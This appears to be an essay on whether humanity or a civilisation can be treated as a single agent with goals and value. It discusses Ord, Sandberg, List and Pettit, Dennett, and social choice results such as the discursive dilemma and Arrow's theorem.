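# Civilisation or single agent: choosing the unit of analysis for long-run value and goals

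## Agents, goals and trends: the terms of the question

"Humanity should secure its future" is a typical sentence in philosophical and scientific writing about the long term. It treats some eight billion living people, and perhaps their descendants, as one agent. Writing it means choosing a unit of analysis, the entity (a person, a group, a state, a culture, a civilisation) to which an argument assigns goals, choices or value. Everyday ethics mostly works with persons, but writers on the far future often work with humanity as a whole, partly because the events that concern them, such as human extinction, would happen to everyone at once. Whether that choice is sound depends on its purpose, since the sentence combines three questions: who should act, whose good counts, and which entity's behaviour explains what happens.

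The unit that makes a decision can differ from the one whose good is at stake and from the one that explains the outcome. In a war, a government decides to fight, but the good at stake is that of soldiers and civilians, and few philosophers would add the state's own suffering to theirs. A historian may trace the outbreak to an economic depression, which neither makes decisions nor has welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* separates the dispute over explanation from those over what exists and who bears moral responsibility, and notes that people quite commonly take the collective side on explanation without taking it on the other two.

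Carelessness about who acts causes practical problems. Lawford-Smith (2015), in *What 'We'?*, argues that popular and academic authors make a mistake when they assign obligations to uncoordinated groups of people. If a reader can do some good only together with others, telling her what "we" must do doesn't tell her what she must do herself. Lawford-Smith defends two alternatives: better people, who coordinate of their own accord when needed, and better groups, which already have a framework for coordinating their members.

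In *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, Sandberg (2025) doubts that a civilisation is a bearer of value, an entity whose good or harm counts for its own sake. He finds it hard to imagine a civilisation suffering while its members do fine. But he thinks it may well be a moral agent, because its members can coordinate their behaviour on a large scale. Humanity could then have duties even if its welfare, as distinct from that of its members, did not matter.

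### Agents and the intentional stance

An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on both in a reasonably consistent way. This definition draws on *Group Agency* (2011), in which the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that organised collectives can be agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List describes an agent as having representational states, which encode how it takes things to be, and motivational states, which encode how it would like them to be. It can also interact with its environment to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. A person who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea and walks to the kitchen meets all these conditions. According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), List and Pettit regard the conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, so on their view an agent need not have a brain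 or feelings. A group agent is a collective that meets the conditions as a whole. Consistency can be difficult for groups even when their members are consistent, and List and Pettit proved an impossibility theorem about combining such members' judgements into consistent group judgements.

Nobody can observe a belief directly by looking inside a firm, so the conditions need a test. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) supplies a prominent one. It distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, the observer uses the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, she assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring this way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, she treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what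 it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will further those goals in the light of those beliefs. For Dennett, anything much of whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires, "whatever its innards" (*Precis of the intentional stance*, 1988), so presumably a group of people could have them too.

Attributing goals to something is justified when it predicts behaviour better than the alternatives do. Dennett gives an example that fails this test. One could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will not move, but everyone knew that beforehand and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. Dennett adds that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds is an objective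 fact. He imagines Martian physicists who could compute the exact motions of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares. They would miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

A firm passes this test. An analyst who knows that a steelmaker wants profit and expects ore prices to rise can predict that it will buy ore now, without knowing which managers will sign the contracts. A traffic jam fails the test, even though it has a shape, can outlast the accident that started it, and creeps backwards along the road as cars leave at the front and join at the rear. The spacing of the cars and the reactions of the drivers already predict everything the jam does, so saying that it wants to survive and seeks out fresh cars would add nothing, as with the lectern. The jam has no goals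 of its own, although its drivers do. List makes a similar contrast between firms or states and the pedestrians who are on a street at a given moment.

List also argues for treating group agents as real. Economists model firms as rational agents, and international relations scholars have modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. If social scientists cannot make sense of a collective's behaviour without ascribing goals to it, he argues, they have a provisional reason to think that it has goals, much as physicists have a reason to believe in electromagnetic fields. List excludes striking workers and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They act together and may share intentions, but he counts only the individuals as agents. A group whose members disagree can still be an agent.

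The step most open to challenge is the claim that observers cannot do without ascribing goals to the group. When members vote strategically, an observer may have to use their private aims to predict what the group will decide next, and the goals ascribed to the group then add little. The dispute remains open. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) asks in its subtitle whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's account with Michael Tomasello's research on how individuals synchronise their intentions. The claim is hard to defend for humanity, because a sceptic can always ask what "humanity wants to survive" predicts that the known aims of states, firms and people do not.

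### What a civilisation is

Sandberg tentatively defines a civilisation as a social structure that holds together over a long range, with close coordination between places and between generations. It alters its surroundings in an organised way, for systematic and lasting reasons. He sets aside the use of "civilisations" for particular societies with cities, irrigation and a division of labour, and the practice of writers calling their own society civilised and others barbarous. His definition does not require fixed institutions. Egypt replaced its institutions dynasty by dynasty, and Japan transformed itself in the Meiji Restoration while arguably remaining the same civilisation. On the largest scale the word covers humanity as a whole, its usual meaning here, although Sandberg grants that it is debatable whether humanity currently coordinates enough to qualify.

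A civilisation in this sense is easily confused with a state, a culture or a species. A state has a government that can take decisions on its behalf, whereas a civilisation may contain many states and outlive them. A culture is a set of practices and values that people can share without coordinating anything. A species is a biological population. Human beings were one species even when their scattered bands had no contact with one another, and those bands would not have met Sandberg's definition. Evidence that the species spread across the globe is therefore not evidence that a civilisation decided to spread. Sandberg's definition already includes coordination and persistent reasons, so a writer who calls humanity a civilisation in this sense has assumed much of what it takes to be an agent.

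A group's trait is summative if it just means that most members have it, and non-summative if it depends on how the group is organised. In Sandberg's example, "Romans are virtuous" is a claim about most Romans, while "Rome expands in a virtuous way" may describe something that institutions, culture and individual acts produce together. A bureaucracy can be slow even if every clerk works fast, and impatient people can own a patient pension fund if its rules keep them from spending the money. A survey of members can establish a summative trait, but establishing a non-summative one requires studying the group's rules and procedures. Sandberg argues that a civilisation could have non-summative virtues. However, a non-summative trait does not by itself make a group an agent, just as a traffic jam is not an agent because it drifts backwards while no car in it is reversing.

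### Individualists and holists

Methodological individualism is the doctrine that social scientists must explain social phenomena by the actions of individuals, and those actions by what the individuals believed and wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* traces it to the sociologist Max Weber. Weber accepted everyday talk of states and companies as if they were persons, but held in *Economy and Society* (1922) that for sociology only individuals are agents, because an observer can understand only their actions from within. He also warned that an individualistic method implies no individualistic system of values, so the doctrine leaves open whose good counts. In the 1950s the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called explanations that reach individuals "rock-bottom" and those that stop short, such as one linking inflation to unemployment, "half-way". Ylikoski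 (2017), in *Methodological Individualism*, quotes Jon Elster's view that all social phenomena are "in principle explicable in ways that only involve individuals". Elster thought this close to trivial, but still used it to criticise some Marxists, who claimed that capitalists maintain a reserve of unemployed workers to hold wages down. He objected that such explanations "postulate a purpose without a purposive actor". He argued that a capitalist who can profit by hiring one more worker has no reason to hold back, since rival firms would get most of the benefit of low wages.

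Holists say that social science needs explanations in terms of institutions, structures or cultures. Émile Durkheim wrote in 1895 that the cause of a social fact lies among earlier social facts and not in states of individual consciousness. Hardly anyone now defends the strong view that social scientists should offer only such explanations, and moderate holists also want explanations in terms of individuals. Their most persuasive cases involve a causal relation that holds however individuals realise it. List and Kai Spiekermann (2013) give the example of the hypothesis that democracies do not go to war with one another. Countries can embody norms of compromise in so many ways that an account of particular voters and ministers would miss what the cases have in common. Daniel Little's "modest holism", discussed in *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism, Volume 2*, similarly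 holds that rules and institutions exist only in people's minds and behaviour, yet some of them explain events whether or not anyone knows how particular people embody them.

The two camps are closer than their names suggest. List argues in *Group agency and social ontology* that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states to groups, and also that group agency has individualistic foundations. One can accept Elster's claim about what can be explained in principle and still treat a firm as an agent. Individualism remains a useful check against assuming that, because an outcome would be good for a group, some member has a reason to bring it about.

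### Trends and rebellion

A trend is a persistent direction of change that no one need have intended. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the example of a path in the woods. The first walker takes the easiest way through and leaves it slightly easier for the next, who is likely to take the same route. Eventually there is a path that nobody planned. Natural selection, economic competition and cultural change are trends with more at stake.

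Rebellion means acting against a trend, either by departing from it or by redirecting it. A walker departs from the trend by pushing through the undergrowth on her own line while others keep wearing the path deeper. To redirect the trend, she must change where other people walk, perhaps by fencing off the path or cutting a better one. A single agent can depart from a trend if it has enough resolve and the means to withstand the consequences, but redirecting one requires the cooperation of many people or power over them.

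The choice of unit can determine the conclusion. Elster pointed out that workers convinced that a revolution would improve their lives may still not join it, because fighting is dangerous and each of them would benefit from the new order anyway. This is a collective action problem, in which each member gains by doing what leaves all of them worse off. Treating the working class as a single agent hides this problem, because a single agent that wanted a revolution and could carry one out would start it. Treating humanity as a single agent hides the same problem when we ask whether humanity will resist competition or selection. Winwood Reade went to the opposite extreme in *The Martyrdom of Man* (1872). He wrote, in a passage Sandberg quotes and disputes, that man is a free agent as an individual and "as a species the offspring of necessity". If Reade was right, individuals can depart from a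 trend but cannot change its direction.

Success can also be judged by two standards, whether an agent keeps its own values and whether it changes the outcome. A religious community that withdraws from the surrounding economy may keep its values for centuries without changing that economy. A firm that detests ruthless competition may defeat its ruthless rivals by copying them, which changes who runs the industry, but the firm loses the values it was fighting for. Departure is the more obvious way to keep one's values and redirection the more obvious way to change the outcome, but competitors may overrun a community that has withdrawn, and a departure that enough people imitate becomes a new trend.

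This report applies these distinctions to eight cases. Four test whether a collective can have goals at all: humanity likened to an adolescent, a committee that contradicts itself, a society that may not keep to its own plans, and states facing the damage to the ozone layer and the climate. The other four test how far the prospects of rebellion depend on whether the rebel is a whole civilisation or one agent within it: T. H. Huxley's comparison of society to a garden, the spread of farming, falling birth rates and the settlement of space.

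## Humanity as one agent: Ord's adolescent and Sandberg's civilisational virtues

The philosopher Toby Ord makes perhaps the fullest case for taking humanity as the unit of analysis in *The Precipice* (2020). The book is about existential risks, which are risks to humanity's long-term potential from extinction or another irreversible disaster, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation. He puts the chance of such a catastrophe at about one in six over the coming century. He blames a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom, and writes that humanity lacks "the maturity, coordination and foresight" to avoid fatal mistakes. His case depends on applying to humanity both maturity, which people usually attribute to a person, and coordination, which they usually attribute to a group.

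### Ord's adolescent

In *Why it's time for a new ethical perspective on humanity* (2020), Ord compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical species lasts around a million years, and humanity is about 200,000 years old, which would make it sixteen in a human life of eighty years. Like many sixteen-year-olds, it has quickly grown stronger and better able to get into trouble, and it takes short-term benefits while neglecting long-term costs, but it has no guardian. In the second chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord adds that an adolescent doesn't need a detailed plan for the rest of her life, but she does need a rough idea of how long it will be to tell which risks are worth running and which abilities are worth acquiring. When people discuss humanity's long term, they mostly mean the next ten or twenty years.

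Humanity's age in this comparison depends on the lifespan one assumes. In a 2019 talk, Ord placed humanity in its "earliest infancy", measured against the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth will stay habitable and the trillions that might be available beyond it. If the span is 500 million years, the sixteen-year-old is less than two weeks old. Kritika Maheshwari's review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, reports a more serious objection from the philosopher James Lenman. If humanity lasts another million years, it is now in its childhood, but if it ends tomorrow, it is now in its old age. A girl who dies at sixteen was still young, because people mature in stages that a doctor can recognise without knowing when they will die, but a species has no such stages. Maheshwari suggests that Ord could answer by giving humanity a goal, the fulfilment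 of its potential, which an early extinction would frustrate. She then asks how anyone could establish that humanity had reached the goal, or that it hadn't reached it already. The analogy is probably best read as a vivid statement of two claims that Ord defends on other grounds, that a great deal may lie ahead and that humanity's power has grown faster than its judgement.

Ord makes more use of what he calls the perspective of humanity. It takes in the whole succession of generations: some hundred billion people who have died, the nearly eight billion living when he wrote, and all those yet to be born. From this perspective, one can assess humanity's dispositions like a person's character, by asking whether they help or undermine its flourishing. Ord calls the good ones civilisational virtues. In his view, humanity lacks prudence when it ignores risks to its entire future, patience when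 it puts the living far above everyone who comes later, and self-discipline when it recognises the importance of the future but still fails to give it priority. He leaves open whether these traits matter morally in themselves or are only useful for diagnosing weaknesses.

He uses the same perspective to derive what he calls a grand strategy for humanity. It begins with existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. Both conditions matter because, as the commentary *What is existential security* points out, even a very low annual risk practically guarantees an eventual catastrophe if it never falls. Ord reckons that humanity would last about a million centuries on average at a risk of one in a million per century, and he would prefer a risk that keeps declining. Once safe, humanity would enter a long reflection, taking as much time as it needs to work out which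 futures are best and which are feasible, with help from moral philosophy, science, economics and other fields. Only then would it start to fulfil its potential. Surviving, thinking and then committing herself is sensible advice for a young person, but it is much harder for many parties to follow, because any of them could cut the reflection short by acting on its own answer.

Ord concedes in his 2020 article that "humanity is not a coherent agent". People disagree deeply, compete constantly and struggle to act together even when they obviously must. He replies that the same is true of all collective agents, yet we still talk about a company's interests or a country's priorities. This understates the difference, because a company whose directors quarrel still has a board that can vote and employees who will carry out its decision. Maheshwari notes that accounts of group agency commonly require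 a rational procedure for deciding as a group, and that humanity as a whole seems to lack one. Ord's better reply, in the same article, is that the point is to ask what we could accomplish if we acted together. That is a fair question about any set of people, even strangers at a bus stop who could together lift a car off someone. But the answer doesn't show that they are an agent or predict what they will do.

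The book also contains a rival explanation for humanity's apparent recklessness, which is that protection from existential risk is a public good and benefits everyone whether or not they have paid for it. Ord reports that the international body charged with upholding the ban on biological weapons has an annual budget of 1.4 million dollars, less than it costs to run an average McDonald's restaurant. A single agent that spent so little would be grossly imprudent. But Britain has less than one per cent of the world's population, so if it acts alone it bears the whole cost and receives about a hundredth of the benefit. Ord puts the share at a fiftieth for Russia, a twentieth for the United States and a fifth for China. A government could therefore look after its own citizens' long-term interests with perfect prudence and still spend very little. If humanity is like a reckless adolescent, it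 needs to think harder about its future, but governments in this position may already understand the future well enough and need an agreement with one another. Ord accepts that the perspective of humanity has limits. He writes that most moral questions arise for individuals or smaller groups, and that even with the largest questions it is sometimes more important to ask how humanity is divided and who has the power and responsibility.

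### Which virtues a civilisation can have

Sandberg takes up Ord's phrase and draws on three accounts of group virtue to defend his claim that a civilisation can have non-summative virtues. Miranda Fricker's account, the most demanding, builds on Margaret Gilbert's idea of a plural subject, a set of people who jointly commit themselves to an action or belief and all know it. For Fricker, a group has a virtue when its members, acting as members, commit themselves to the virtue's aim because it is good, and reliably achieve it. Jurors who are careless in private life could still form a fair jury. T. Ryan Byerly and Meghan Byerly propose that a group has a virtue to the extent that it is disposed to behave in ways characteristic of that virtue when circumstances call for it. Donald Beggs requires only stable virtuous behaviour, whatever the motives, even if no individual member deserves credit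 for the virtue.

Traders who each want to make money may together bring about general prosperity without any of them aiming at it. Sandberg concludes that such a market is virtuous on Beggs's account but not on Fricker's or the Byerlys'. It fails Fricker's because nobody has committed to the good end. Why it fails the Byerlys' is less clear, since a market that reliably feeds a city does seem disposed to do what a generous agent would do. Sandberg's verdict on their account holds only if behaviour "characteristic" of generosity has to come from something like a generous motive.

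Sandberg's best example of civilisational virtue is humanity becoming greener. Scientists noticed environmental risks, and activists and intellectuals brought them to public attention. National and international organisations then deliberated and responded with laws, treaties, funding and public information, and the resulting institutions now guide further action. Unlike the market, this process includes people who wanted the good outcome and worked for it in their official roles, though they were a small minority of humanity. Sandberg argues that a collective subject may not need an explicit agreement, since nobody can choose whether to belong to human civilisation. This removes one obstacle to counting humanity as a plural subject, but billions of people still have not made the necessary commitment. Fricker's account therefore fits particular institutions better than it fits humanity. The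 Byerlys' account suits humanity best because it allows virtue to come in degrees, so humanity could be patient to a small extent.

The market example also makes it harder to attribute vices to a civilisation. As Sandberg says, nobody desires climate change and nobody can cause it alone. If traders' unintended production of wealth does not make a market generous, it is unclear why the unintended warming of the planet should make humanity reckless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* also leaves open whether "our" damaging the environment is something we do jointly. Even if recklessness is a failure to take care and requires no bad intention, the charge against humanity depends on whether it could have limited the warming, just as we blame a careless driver because she could have braked.

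Not every personal virtue has a counterpart at this scale. A civilisation that feels neither pleasure nor pain cannot be temperate, and one without neighbours has no occasion for modesty or wit. Sandberg thinks virtues concerned with knowledge carry over most easily. For example, the scientific community's procedures can weed out mistakes and select better theories even though individual researchers are biased. His other candidates include caution, courage, patience, environmental care and the responsible development of technology. He insists that the reasons for a civilisation's peace matter. A totalitarian world state might have no wars, as might a world of rivals who each expect annihilation if they attack, but a properly peaceful civilisation defuses its conflicts without violence.

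Virtues belong to a character, so Sandberg also has to show that humanity has one. He points to how differently past societies expanded. Vikings wintered opportunistically and then settled, Greek cities planned their colonies, and China grew mainly by integrating and governing new territory. He attributes these contrasts to differences in how much weight a society gives to future gains, how much risk it will bear, how it forms beliefs and how it combines its members' contributions. Since these could have been otherwise, he infers that global civilisation plausibly has a character too. The examples count against the theory that all mature societies end up behaving alike. They are weaker evidence that humanity as a whole has a character, because a world containing Vikings, Greeks and Chinese need not have had any single attitude to risk. Sandberg would have to show that today's institutions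 combine regional dispositions into a global one, which he presents more as a possibility than as a finding.

He is cautious about autonomy as well. For him, an autonomous agent controls what it does through rational reflection and its own choices. Humanity can reflect through international organisations and public debate, for example, but these have little control over what it does, because no authority stands above the states. Still, courts, treaties and shared norms sometimes achieve global change, as with the Montreal Protocol and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sandberg does not think autonomy would require a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, since we call people autonomous even though their impulses conflict. He concludes that humanity has little autonomy now but far more than it had a few centuries ago, and that it may gain more as global discussion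 and coordination grow, perhaps partly through artificial intelligence. This is more defensible than claiming that humanity is already an agent, and it fits Maheshwari's suggestion that we ask what steps humanity could take to become one.

### Does history leave a civilisation any choice?

Better institutions would not help if laws of history determined the outcome anyway. Winwood Reade based his contrast between the free individual and the bound species on a comparison with atoms. He wrote that a single man is an enigma, but "as a whole he is a mathematical problem". Sandberg gives the example of a gas, whose pressure and temperature respond to the surroundings in a regular way, so a physicist can predict them without tracking every molecular collision, which nobody could do. Physicists call this scale separation. If market prices, public opinion and economic growth behave similarly, the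 course of history does not depend on what people intend, and it makes no sense to praise or blame humanity for it.

Ord holds nearly the reverse of Reade's view. In his talk he said that illness or war may disrupt each of our lives, while "humanity's future is almost entirely within humanity's control". His estimates partly support this, since they attribute the greatest risks to human action rather than to asteroids or volcanoes. But the absence of outside force doesn't show that humanity can control what it does. People in a panicking crowd cannot stop rushing towards the exit, even though nobody outside the crowd is forcing them.

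Sandberg answers Reade with Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks the belief that social scientists can discover where history is going. Popper argued that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that to this extent nobody can predict it scientifically, because predicting a new idea in full would mean already having it. He did not rule out every social prediction, and an economist may still forecast how a shortage will affect prices. In the terms of the gas analogy, Sandberg says, scale separation fails. He compares history to an earthquake, which probably begins when a single crystal grain slips under strain and sets others moving. Earthquake sizes follow a very regular distribution, but small-scale accidents determine when a particular earthquake strikes and how large it becomes. In human affairs, individual actions also create lasting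 institutions that alter later events.

Popper also distinguished laws from trends. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend is a run of events at a particular time and place that lasts only as long as the circumstances sustaining it. Population growth, his example, may persist for centuries and then change within a decade. He thought historicists mistook trends for laws because they forgot those circumstances. If he is right, the fact that competition has always pushed societies in some direction does not prove that it always will. But someone has to be able to change the circumstances, and if they include rivalry among many states, perhaps no one can, in which case the trend would constrain people much as a law would.

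Sandberg's historical example is the 1944 Bretton Woods conference, which set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank and made the dollar the world's reserve currency. The outcome depended on who attended, what ideas they brought and a fair number of chance events during the meeting. He adds that many other institutions with worldwide effects, including the United Nations and the World Wide Web, seem to have come from individuals or small groups. He concludes that the argument from macrohistory against civilisational agency fails.

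It does fail as an argument for necessity, but he has established only contingency, which does not imply agency. An earthquake is contingent on a slipping grain, yet it has no goals. The more Bretton Woods depended on chance, the less it looks like the work of an agent called humanity. An agent that wanted a stable monetary order would have found another way to reach one if a key delegate had fallen ill, just as a thirsty person finds another tap when the first is broken. The agents most clearly at work in 1944 were the delegates and their governments. One government could also undo a central part of the system, as the United States did in 1971 when it stopped exchanging dollars for gold. Popper is also an awkward source to cite for humanity's agency, since the same book defends explanation in terms of individuals and opposes attempts to plan society as a whole.

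Predictability does not count against agency, since Dennett's test depends on it. Laws of history would threaten humanity's agency only if they operated regardless of what people or their institutions wanted. Sandberg comes closer to showing agency when he answers the opposite objection, that history is an unpredictable sum of individual acts with too little structure for reasons to play any part. He replies that people build institutions to reduce uncertainty, and that large ones, such as the medieval Catholic Church, have processed information and coordinated action across whole civilisations. This is the right kind of evidence, but it shows agency more directly in the Church than in Christendom, and less directly still in humanity.

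### From acting as one to mattering as one

Even if humanity were an agent, it would not follow that its good counts separately from that of its members. Ord mostly finds the value of the future in people's lives and achievements, but one of his arguments needs more. As a young man, he took comfort in thinking that extinction would leave nobody behind to suffer. He now sees the same mistake in Epicurus, who taught that death is not bad for us because we will not be there to feel it. If Ord stepped into traffic, his life would go worse by being shorter, even though nothing bad would have been added to it. He argues that extinction this century would be bad in the same way, because it would shorten the life of humanity. In the traffic case, Ord loses the years. When humanity ends early, the people killed lose the rest of their lives, but that is only a tiny part of the lost future. The people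 who would have come later never exist, and philosophers dispute whether someone who never exists can lose anything. For the parallel to be exact, humanity itself would have to be the loser, and Ord does not argue that humanity is a bearer of value.

John Rawls gave the classic warning against this kind of reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person may sensibly endure the dentist's drill to avoid years of toothache, because she will benefit herself. Rawls objected that utilitarians apply the same reasoning to a whole society and allow larger gains to some people to outweigh losses to others, as if everyone were parts of one person. This neglects what philosophers call the separateness of persons. Treating humanity as a single adolescent extends the reasoning across generations. A teenager who saves for university is prudent, but if the present generation saves for people living in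 ten thousand years, the savers won't be alive to benefit. Sandberg notices the same shift with patience. A patient person waits for rewards within her own lifetime, whereas a patient civilisation might leave its coal in the ground for later generations and make people now alive worse off.

Jim Holt, reviewing Ord's book in The New York Review of Books in 2021, used a simple calculation to show how large the sacrifice could become. It assumes that every century of civilisation has the same value, V, and that the risk of extinction is constant. At a risk of one in six per century, humanity can expect about six more centuries, worth 6V. If people now alive could permanently halve the risk, the expected value would rise to 12V, a gain worth six times the present century. If they could remove all human-caused risks, leaving only a natural risk of one in ten thousand, the expected value would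 be 10,000V. The safer the future becomes, the more it is worth and the more sacrifice it could justify, and Holt concludes that we would become "moral slaves" to it. Rawls had raised a similar worry about saving between generations, where utilitarian reasoning may require poor early generations to make heavy sacrifices for richer later ones.

Ord's reply does not rely on humanity being one agent. He writes that he would care no less if his wife fell ill at a conference in Kenya than if she fell ill at home in Oxford, and that distance in time should matter no more than distance in space. This is a case for impartiality between separate people, and Holt's sum follows from adding up their good, whether or not we picture them as a single life. Picturing humanity as a single life makes the addition look like ordinary prudence, which hardly anyone questions, when it is a contested principle about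 how to trade one person's good against another's. Derek Parfit, Ord's mentor, took a more radical position in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that the unity of a single life is less deep than we suppose, which makes the boundaries between lives less important. The separateness of people matters least where everyone stands to lose, so nobody needs to think of humanity as one person to want to deflect an asteroid that would kill everyone.

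Holt prefers a justification that starts from people now alive. Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that humanity will die out soon after our own deaths, for instance because everyone has become infertile. He argues that much of what we do, such as searching for a cure for cancer or trying to build fairer institutions, would then lose its point. So present people have a reason to want humanity to continue. This reason weakens for times further in the future, which Holt welcomes because it limits the sacrifice asked of present people. That weakening is a serious drawback for anyone who believes that people a million years from now matter as much as we do.

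Group consciousness would connect agency to value more directly, since a collective that could feel would presumably have a good of its own. Eric Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists hold that consciousness comes from the way matter is organised. He thinks they would attribute it to intelligent aliens with scattered bodies, or with colonies of insects in place of brains. The United States also takes in information, monitors itself and responds flexibly to threats, so materialists need a principled reason to exclude it. Christian List, who accepts that states and firms are agents, reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. He drew on integrated information theory, according to which consciousness depends on how far a system integrates information, so that the whole contains more than its parts do separately. Organisations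 integrate information far less than their members' brains do, so he concluded that they probably have no subjective experience.

Both arguments are conditional. A reader who finds a conscious United States absurd may take Schwitzgebel's reasoning as evidence against materialism, and List calls his own argument tentative because it depends on a disputed theory of consciousness. The dispute matters less for humanity, because Schwitzgebel's case relies on how a state organises itself to guard its borders and keep track of itself, and humanity does much less of this than the United States. Humanity would also do worse on List's criterion than a well-run firm. Sandberg notes that Schwitzgebel takes no position on whether a conscious group would have moral status. At present there is little reason to add humanity's own welfare to that of the people in it.

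### Advice to humanity and advice to a person

Ord suggests that once we know what the group should do, each person's role becomes clearer. This works when the others will play their parts. Suppose that a village ought to build a dam and that the work takes a hundred people. If ninety-nine turn up, the last villager should join them. If only three do, a fourth would be wasting her work, and she would do better to dig a ditch around her own house or persuade her neighbours to help. The village should build the dam in both cases. When we advise humanity as a whole, we treat everyone's behaviour as open to choice, but one person has to take most of it as given.

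Humanity may, for example, have excellent reasons to hold a long reflection, postponing irreversible decisions until it has thought them through. But a government that postpones them alone, while its rivals press ahead, does not give humanity time to think and may lose its influence over the result. The virtues also change when they are applied to a person instead of humanity. Somebody who gives up a comfortable career to work on preventing pandemics does what a prudent humanity would want, but for her it is closer to generosity, because most of the benefit goes to others. Humanity's self-interest therefore gives her no self-interested reason to do it, apart from her own small share of the risk and whatever she gains, as Scheffler describes, from the thought that her projects will outlive her.

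Ord's conduct illustrates the gap. He regards existential risk as the central issue of our time and has given the proceeds of his book to organisations that work on humanity's long-term future. Yet he told an audience in 2019 that he still donated from his income to global health charities, as he had since founding Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their earnings to effective charities. He added that a person's fit for a job, or an unusually good opportunity, could make her work at least ten times more valuable, enough to justify choosing a cause that ranks lower for the world as a whole. Someone choosing a career usually has to pick one cause, whereas humanity can divide its effort among many.

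## A committee that contradicts itself: why members' goals may not add up to a group's

Maheshwari's objection to Ord was that humanity lacks a rational procedure for deciding as a group. Majority voting, the obvious way to combine billions of opinions into one, doesn't reliably provide such a procedure. Even when three people each hold consistent opinions, the majority's opinions can form a set that no consistent agent could hold.

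### The discursive dilemma

A town committee has to decide whether to build a flood wall. Its three members agree that the town should build one if the river is going to flood (P) and a wall would hold the water back (Q), but not otherwise. They vote on P, on Q, and on whether both are true.

| | P: the river will flood | Q: a wall would hold | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes | yes | yes |
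| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Ann believes that the river will flood and that a wall would hold. Ben expects a flood but thinks no wall could stop it, while Carla trusts the wall but doesn't expect a flood. Each member's views are consistent. The committee, however, accepts that the river will flood and that a wall would hold, yet denies that both are true, so a builder couldn't tell from its minutes whether to start work.

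The contradiction arises because the majorities for P and Q share only one member. Ann and Ben carry P, and Ann and Carla carry Q. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found the same pattern in courts. Most judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant's conduct breached it, while only a minority finds him liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and argue that it can affect any group that has to back its decisions with reasons, from promotions committees to churches and governments. The votes can be months apart, as in their example of a political party that promises lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Each promise may have majority support while a majority opposes the cuts that would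 pay for them.

### Condorcet's cycle and Arrow's theorem

Preferences can fail to add up in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered the study of collective choice in the eighteenth century. Condorcet discovered that majority preferences can run in a circle. Suppose the committee later has money for a library, a pool or a park.

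| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | library | pool | park |
| Ben | pool | park | library |
| Carla | park | library | pool |

Ann and Carla prefer the library to the pool, Ann and Ben prefer the pool to the park, and Ben and Carla prefer the park to the library. Whatever the committee chooses, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative. A chair might put two options to the vote and then set the winner against the third. If she starts with the library and the pool, the library wins and then loses to the park. Whichever option she holds back for the second round will win, so an observer could predict the result better from the chair's preferences than from the committee's.

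In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a different voting rule would not solve the problem. He asked which procedures turn people's rankings of some options into a collective ranking. The answer, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* explains, is that none does so while meeting certain conditions on the people's freedom to form their own preferences and on the rationality of the result. In the now standard version, two or more people rank at least three options, and no rule satisfies all five of these conditions:

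| Condition | What it requires | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every combination of consistent individual rankings | Excluding rankings because they cause trouble |
| Collective ordering | The group's ranking covers every pair of options and contains no cycles | Leaving two options uncompared, or going round in a circle |
| Pareto principle | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group | Overruling a unanimous preference, for example because of tradition |
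| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two | Letting opinions about the park affect whether the library beats the pool |
| Non-dictatorship | No member's preferences prevail whatever everyone else wants | Giving one person the last word on everything |

The independence condition is the least obvious. Borda's voting method violates it. The method gives each option two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Suppose that three members of a five-member committee rank the library first, the pool second and the park third, while the other two rank the pool first, the park second and the library third. The pool beats the library by seven points to six. If those two had ranked the library second and the park third, the library would have won by eight points to seven, although nobody would have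 changed their mind about whether a library is better than a pool. The two who want a pool therefore have a reason to rank the library last even if they quite like it.

Voting insincerely to get a better result is called strategic voting. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if three or more options can win, every voting rule short of dictatorship sometimes gives someone a reason to do it. But List notes in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* that if members are choosing a point on an agreed scale, such as a tax rate, taking the median of their answers gives nobody a reason to lie, under plausible assumptions. Someone who wants a rate above the median cannot raise the median by exaggerating, because her answer is already above it.

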